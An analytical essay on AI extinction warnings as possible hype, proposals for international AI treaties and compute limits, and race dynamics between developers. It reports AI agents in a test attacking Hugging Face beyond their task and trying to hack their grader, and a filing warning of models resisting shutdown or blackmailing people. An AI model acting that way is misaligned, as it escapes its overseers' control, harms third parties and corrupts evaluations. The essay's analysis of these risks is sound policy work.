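Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, made the complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the academic *Journal of Cyber Policy*. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In the paper's subtitle, Mueller calls it "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

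These critics accuse AI companies of using warnings of catastrophe to advertise their products, to divert attention from present harms, and to delay regulation by tying it to machines that do not exist yet. A company could do any one of these without the others, and each accusation requires different evidence.

### Whether fear sells AI

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Customers may conclude that they need it, and investors may conclude that whoever owns it will own much of the economy. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that claims about AGI are central to the companies' pitch for investment. Among its sources is a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, was already worth $30 billion,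 although it had nothing to sell at the time.

Investors will clearly pay a great deal for the promise of superintelligence, but it is less clear that they pay extra because it might be dangerous. The promise would presumably be worth at least as much to them if nobody thought superintelligence might kill people.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". The companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations, but the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses. They also increase opposition to data centres, which were already unpopular. Kantrowitz is not a "doomer" himself, and he calls the 10% estimates guesswork that only looks mathematical because it includes a percentage.

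AI stocks fell on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%. Intel lost 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* asked who would pay for the leases, debt and power contracts if the race slowed.

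These falls are weak evidence against the idea that fear sells AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September, so the falls do not show what investors thought of the companies issuing the warnings. SoftBank is the closest substitute, but Altman had also just ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, which would have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders whatever they thought about extinction.

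Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet even rose that day, while Nvidia fell. The three that rose spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, and investors seem to have reasoned that a slower race would let them spend less. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that existing models would still serve customers during a pause in training, and he expected no material slowdown. If he is right, Kantrowitz exaggerates what a pause would cost. A slowdown that every rival joined might suit a company already ahead, which is a more plausible commercial motive for Amodei's proposal than publicity.

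### The stock market listings

Altman said September was an "ill-advised moment" for a listing and cited safety concerns. If fear helps sell AI, September should have been a good time to list. But companies also postpone listings for less flattering reasons, and safety is a respectable reason to give in public. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) noted that Anthropic went ahead.

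Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks to investors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay switched on, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* notes that the listed risks also include Dario Amodei's reputation.

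This list of risks is weak evidence that the company is either promoting itself or being unusually frank. American law requires a company to disclose what could hurt its investors, and a thorough list protects the company if investors later sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

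Anthropic's statements about its own finances are more informative. In a document that it had strong legal reasons to make accurate, Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident could bring public backlash and stricter regulation, and that this could hurt its business even if another company's model caused the harm.

The founders' letter in the same filing is closer to a sales pitch. The founders write that they started Anthropic largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The letter advertises the company's caution more than the technology's power. If AI were harmless, that caution would be worth little, and Anthropic would lose one of the main things that distinguish it from its rivals. The advertising version of the hype claim is most convincing here, because a company known for safety benefits when people think safety matters, though it also benefits from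 actually being safe.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. It raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Kantrowitz had thought the warnings might hurt both companies' listings, but he was wrong about Anthropic's.

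Ten weeks of talk about extinction evidently did not deter investors, but it may not have attracted them either. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Investors would probably have wanted shares in a company growing thirteenfold whatever its chief executive said about extinction.

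The warnings may also prove expensive in court. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Every public warning from a company's own leaders helps its opponents show that the company knew of the danger, and few businesses would choose advertising that could be used against them in this way.

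### Whether company heads believe their warnings

Some of the people who now run AI companies voiced these fears long before they had AI products to sell. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and released ChatGPT more than seven years after the post. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while working at Google, although the paper deals with accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase and barely mentions extinction.

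These statements make it very unlikely that Altman or Legg invented the danger to sell chatbots. But the fear did help to create OpenAI, years before it could help to sell a product. The founders recruited researchers and donors by presenting the company as a safer developer of powerful AI than Google.

In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees alerting regulators to safety risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes this complaint as a sign that OpenAI was not using existential risk as a distraction. That seems too quick, because a company might welcome vague warnings about the future from its chief executive and still fear an engineer's specific warning about a current model.

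Several critics do not accuse the industry of lying. Ball writes that the technology companies have been so successful with their myth that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Bode thinks the researchers who resigned are frightened and foolish. Kantrowitz says many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe AI could harm humanity, but points out that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Coxon gave up his shares when he left, which is evidence against greed in his case, though fame could also be a motive.

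The most defensible form of the hype claim therefore doesn't assume that anyone is lying. People tend to keep beliefs that flatter them and help them raise money. An engineer who thinks language models are useful but overrated is less likely to join a frontier company, and probably less likely to be put in charge of one. The industry could end up full of sincere people whose shared conviction comes as much from this sorting as from the evidence.

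### Diverting attention from present harms

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives make existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small by flooding the debate with harms that might happen one day. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group that monitors automated decision-making. He thinks this method is more effective than the one the tobacco industry used. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the growing evidence that smoking was harmful, and they decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. AI executives, he argues, do not bother to cast doubt on the harms that already exist.

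Kayser-Bril himself says this strategy would be radically new. Even the nuclear industry, which faces a real risk of catastrophe, always played it down. Swoboda and colleagues also note that tobacco and energy executives typically minimised risks. This record is also a reason to doubt Kayser-Bril's explanation. If businesses nearly always minimise the dangers of their products, a business that emphasises them may simply be worried. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document that describes the strategy. He thinks it more likely that company heads noticed how well the story worked than that they agreed on it in secret.

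He relies partly on the pause letter of March 2023, noting that none of the executives behind it followed the plan. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but it does not apply to Altman or Amodei, who did not sign.

Critics of the extinction warnings have often said that they distract people from the present risks of AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, quotes it as calling such stories fearmongering and "not constructive". For a long time, though, hardly anyone checked whether the stories distract people.

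*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

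The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. Some also rated how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

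Reading headlines about extinction generally did not make people care less about immediate harms, as it should have if the accusation of distraction were right. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller rise in the immediate-harm ratings, which could have been due to chance.

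In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They asked the same question in the larger third experiment and found no drop. Overall, participants thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

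The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. It also provides little evidence about lawmakers, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while a legislature has time to pass only a few laws. Hoes made a similarly limited claim when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

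In a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They say that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They did not test whether such messages distract people from other harms, and several of them have a professional interest in the answer because they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. But their finding fits that of Hoes and Gilardi. If most people don't respond much to warnings about extinction, those warnings are a poor way for a company to occupy the public's attention.

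The accusation is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and leads politicians to write laws about future risks. Swoboda and colleagues examine each of these claims and find little support for any of them. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. The evidence about lawmakers consists only of examples. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

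Risto Uuk, one of these authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, so he is hardly neutral. They concede that Britain's 2023 summit concentrated on existential risk and that some trade-off between existential risk and present harms is possible. Their examples show that politicians can attend to both, but not how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody else has found a convincing way to measure that either.

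### Putting regulation off

Diversion and delay often appear in the same argument, but one can occur without the other. A government might pay close attention to deepfakes and still accept that serious regulation of AI companies should wait until their machines are truly dangerous. Kayser-Bril thinks something like this happened in the European Union. The Commission's documents from 2021 discussed proven risks and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had drawn up for themselves. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject.

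The order of events suggests but does not show that one caused the next. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which set rules for present-day uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and added duties for the makers of the most capable models. European politicians who wanted a weaker law had little need to use superintelligence as an excuse, because they argued mostly that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

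Whether a warning delays regulation depends on what the speaker asks for. A law that applies only once AI reaches some distant level of capability requires nothing of its supporters today. The demands of autumn 2026 were more immediate. Sanders wants a ban now, and Amodei has asked for a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself, although his own company is working on AI that does this.

Still, neither proposal would do much to help a patient whose insurer uses software to deny coverage. Stilgoe's worry about neglecting "the technology in front of us" holds even if Sanders and Amodei are sincere, because Congress could pass a law on superintelligence and think it had dealt with AI.

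After three weeks of alarm, six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary promise, and no new law bound them. This outcome is consistent with the strategy Kayser-Bril describes, but the extinction warnings probably did not persuade Trump to put off regulation he would otherwise have supported. He had opposed binding rules on AI long before the alarm began, and he called the danger a hoax.

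### Why the motive does not settle the question

Showing that a company benefits from a warning doesn't show that the warning is insincere or false, though the hype claim is often presented as if it did. A company that sells smoke detectors profits when people fear fire, but its executives may also fear fire, and the danger is real. Similarly, Anthropic's leaders can believe that AI might kill everyone and also benefit from a reputation for saying so, whether or not they are right.

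People also profit from denying the danger. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as totally unfounded in the same week that they reduced his company's value by more than 3%. Nick Clegg made a version of the distraction argument when he ran global affairs at Meta, saying that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. He may have been right, and Bender, who has no AI company to protect, agrees with him. If having a stake in the answer were enough to disqualify a claim, we would have to reject many of the loudest reassurances as well as the warnings.

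What Amodei stands to gain matters because the public has to take AI companies' word for much of what it knows about the danger. The companies control access to their most advanced models and decide which of their tests to publish. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to train and release models only as fast as safety allows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would not bend to "either business or political pressure". He has also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. If they are free to publish what they find, the public will have less need to guess at his motives.

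## The case for binding international rules

People who want binding international rules start from the limits of independent evaluation. Independent evaluators inside Anthropic can report on Anthropic, but they can do nothing about a rival that refuses to let them in or a laboratory in a country whose government does not want them. Supporters of binding rules argue that an AI catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it, that developers will not stop on their own, and that if one country forces its developers to stop, developers elsewhere will continue. They conclude that the rules must bind every state able to build the most advanced systems.

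### A catastrophe would cross borders

This is easiest to accept for loss of control, because a system that escaped its developers could spread over the internet to any country. Amodei thinks a smaller version of this may be close. During a test in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

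Many of AI's harms stay within one country. A government can pass a law on biased hiring programs or insurers' software without China's consent. That is a reason to leave those harms out of a treaty, but it doesn't show that a treaty is unnecessary for harms that cross borders.

A harder objection to answer is that societies usually live with dangerous technology by building defences. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that defences may come too late even where they would eventually work. Engineers might one day secure every important computer system, but AI able to attack those systems would probably arrive first. With biological weapons, attack may remain cheaper than defence. The point about timing is a good one, though a developer could shorten the dangerous period by giving defenders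 its model first.

### Developers will not stop alone

No leading laboratory paused when the open letter of March 2023 asked them to. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say the companies face a collective action problem, in which each might prefer that all of them stop but none wants to stop alone. They cite Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

The companies did show some restraint in 2026, when Anthropic and Meta each delayed a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks such restraint could spread without a law. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

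Something similar happened in September, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. But letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead, so this is weak evidence that restraint would spread if companies had to give up more. Musk's support for pacing was also rather limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him as saying that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Amodei himself wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, rather than relying on goodwill.

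### One country's rules move the work elsewhere

A strict national law could let foreign rivals catch up, which is a bigger worry than companies moving abroad to escape it, since data centres are hard to move. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American level in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would need a couple of years. These are rough estimates from 2025, based on the gaps between the leading models at the time.

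However, the United States and its friends can also slow other countries down. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. By withholding these chips and machines, Washington can restrain Chinese developers without Beijing's agreement. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is already so far behind that the West could keep its lead despite a slowdown.

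But some chips get past a blockade. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that the field uses as a unit of computing power). China's own chip industry is also growing. And as developers find more efficient methods, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. American rules could therefore provide only a temporary delay. Whether that is enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while the MIRI researchers think the research might take decades.

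### Why the rules must bind every leading state

Even if these arguments are right, a treaty is only worth having if it can work. Aschenbrenner doubted this because governments would want the power that superintelligence offered. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would give no one power if it also killed whoever built it first, so governments that understood this would give it up in their own interest.

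That answer works well for a government that thinks disaster is nearly certain, but less well for one that believes Hubinger's figure of somewhat more than 10%. Such a government might take the gamble, especially if it expected a rival to take it anyway. The researchers object that states refuse far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power, but states have accepted very large risks in military rivalries. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

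Other opponents of binding rules fear the governments that would enforce them more than they fear AI. The MIRI researchers concede that monitoring chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse, but they think it would be worse for a handful of people to control a superintelligence.

### What the proposals would forbid

Advocates of international rules want very different things. The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Its organisers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of AI practices to ban. Their examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and building systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission. Other AI development could continue. Governments would choose the red lines and who enforces them.

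The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

A federal department would enforce Sanders's bill, but Congress cannot legislate for laboratories in Shanghai. Part of the bill's definition of superintelligence resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which covers an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors cannot test a model for that ability before it is trained, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can confidently predict at that stage what a new AI will be able to do. They therefore propose limiting the computing power used in training, which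 inspectors can measure.

Other proposals would slow AI development without forbidding it. In July 2026 AI company employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. His essay, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, covered on the day it appeared, proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits independent evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
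2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and anyone can verify it.

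Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he insists that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models can teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong, so researchers could now use the extra time. In his November essay, he still describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

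The MIRI draft is the only one of these proposals that states could sign as a treaty, but MIRI does not expect them to do so soon.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research takes. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. A technical body under the council would run inspections.

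The treaty's central limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could refuse, so a Chinese official could stop a medium-sized project in California and an American official could stop one in Beijing. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no permission.

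The upper limit is strict, at about a third of the computing that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model it released in 2024. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but would ban training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared building open to monitoring. Each state would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and a broken chip would count as a working one until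 officials certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property and could still use it for permitted work.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether a company is running an existing model or training a new one. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so linking them with slow cables lets a company serve its customers but makes large training runs impractical. As further checks, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun computations the company had declared.

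Limits on computing power would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom officials could interview, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers.

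A state that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, other members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The same would apply to states that had never joined, although treaties do not normally bind outsiders. Lawyers also dispute how far the UN Charter's right of self-defence allows a state to strike first. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters as it left.

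### What a state could hide

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the ban's limit, and estimate by when the authorities would find them.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Expected discovery after the treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
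| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On these figures, a hidden cluster of almost any size could nearly finish one banned run before anybody found it. The drafters also expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years to find, which conflicts with the treaty's own 120-day deadline for states to find every cluster above 16 chips.

A single run at the limit would not be a disaster, because developers passed that level long ago. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips almost four months. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with that many chips from their heat, power lines and construction. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

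The hardest case is therefore a government that hides a few thousand chips and some good researchers. With 1,000 chips, the larger run would take more than three years. But if the researchers secretly kept tripling efficiency each year, as is usual, after three years they would need only one twenty-seventh of the computing for the same result. Whistleblowers might expose such a project, though doing so would be much riskier in a police state than in California.

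The voting rules make things worse because an inspection of a suspected secret site requires the consensus of the Executive Council. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the drafters borrowed these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

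The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries keep spying on each other, and by letting any member act without the council's permission in an emergency. The threat of attack may be enough to make less powerful countries comply. Between the United States and China, enforcement would mean one nuclear power attacking the other's data centres, which neither would do lightly.

One of the drafters' assumptions is also out of date. They allowed people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI was progressing faster mainly because it could help build the next generation of AI. If he is right, inspectors would also need to know what people were using the models for. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive monitoring and might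 become impossible if governments waited too long.

### Nuclear, biological and ozone agreements

Supporters of a treaty often point out that states have agreed to control dangerous technology before. Scher and colleagues use such precedents as evidence that states will accept a given kind of rule, not that the rule will work.

Nuclear arms control provides the closest model for verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Most experts credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and all built bombs, and North Korea left and tested one in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member.

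AI chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways, since both are hard to make and possible to count. But unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability shrinks by two thirds every year, and a trained model can be copied onto a memory stick. The bigger difference is that the world can tolerate some failures of nuclear control. Four additional nuclear states in half a century is a respectable record for an arms treaty. If the MIRI researchers are right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a similar record for an AI treaty would mean extinction.

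The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which co-sponsored it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. States tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing partly that inspectors would expose its companies' secrets without catching cheats.

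A hidden AI research team would present much the same problem, because a few people in an ordinary building can do the work and it looks like legitimate science. Training a frontier model is easier to detect, as long as it still takes an enormous data centre. The temptation to cheat may be stronger with AI, though, because few governments think superintelligence would be useless. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because his generals had little use for them. MIRI's drafters cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that states can forbid a technology before it spreads, but armies gave up little in that case too.

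The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of these agreements. Every UN member has joined. Members report their own production and restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

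Scientists could catch that violation because the gas ends up in air that anyone can sample, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. Industry could also replace the chemicals with others that kept refrigerators cold, so countries lost little by complying. Some companies may accept specialised AI for medicine or driving as a similar substitute for superintelligence, but a general who wants a decisive advantage over his enemies will not. Still, the protocol shows that outsiders can catch a large state breaking its promises, and that the state may then change course without being bombed.

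### Where diplomacy stands

No binding treaty limits how powerful AI systems can be. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The briefing created no obligations, but the council can impose them on every UN member, so it is an obvious place to seek a global rule. However, the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

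The United States and China reached a modest agreement of their own that week, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they set up a dialogue that would meet by November. They also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the official statements, both of which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names cast doubt on the claim by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI super intelligence. The dialogue covers AI in general under either name, and neither government promised to limit anything.

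On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because two governments that measure danger differently would struggle to agree on a limit.

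When Amodei praised the White House's diplomacy on 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen summit, he cited only the September agreement. This weakly suggests that the summit produced nothing larger.

China's government says it wants international rules, but on different terms. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China generally prefers the United Nations to groups of democracies, and it objects to American restrictions on chips. After Amodei's September essay, the state-run newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance, according to Alberto.

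The newspaper had some grounds for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. On those terms, China would be helping to preserve an American lead. MIRI's draft would offer China an equal seat on the council and an end to the race, and it lists the loss of the American lead as a drawback. That makes the plan fairer to China but probably less likely to win support in Washington.

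The drafters also propose a slower path that starts with joint declarations and hotlines, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. The September agreement is an early step on that path. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had already been negotiating about tests for years. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, the last month before the deadline that the Global Call for AI Red Lines set for an agreement.

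## Why competition between developers is used to argue both for speed and for restraint

People who want a treaty and people who want the United States to move faster often share the fear that if one developer holds back, another will build the technology anyway. Supporters of a treaty conclude that somebody must restrain all the developers together, while their opponents conclude that the United States should build it first.

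### How a race to the bottom works

In a simple example, two companies each plan to test a new model for six months before releasing it. One worries that the other will reach customers first, so it cuts its testing to four months. The other finds out, or suspects it, and cuts to three. Neither gains much of a lead, and both models are more dangerous. This race to the bottom can happen without either company being reckless, since each would have been happy to test for six months if the other had done the same.

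Companies get into this position only if coming first is worth a lot to them and caution takes time. It also matters who suffers when something goes wrong. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too.

In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on their research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe along the way from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so his model illustrates how much a race could matter but is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

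### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known attempt to work out how far such a race would go is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

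A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its hostility toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

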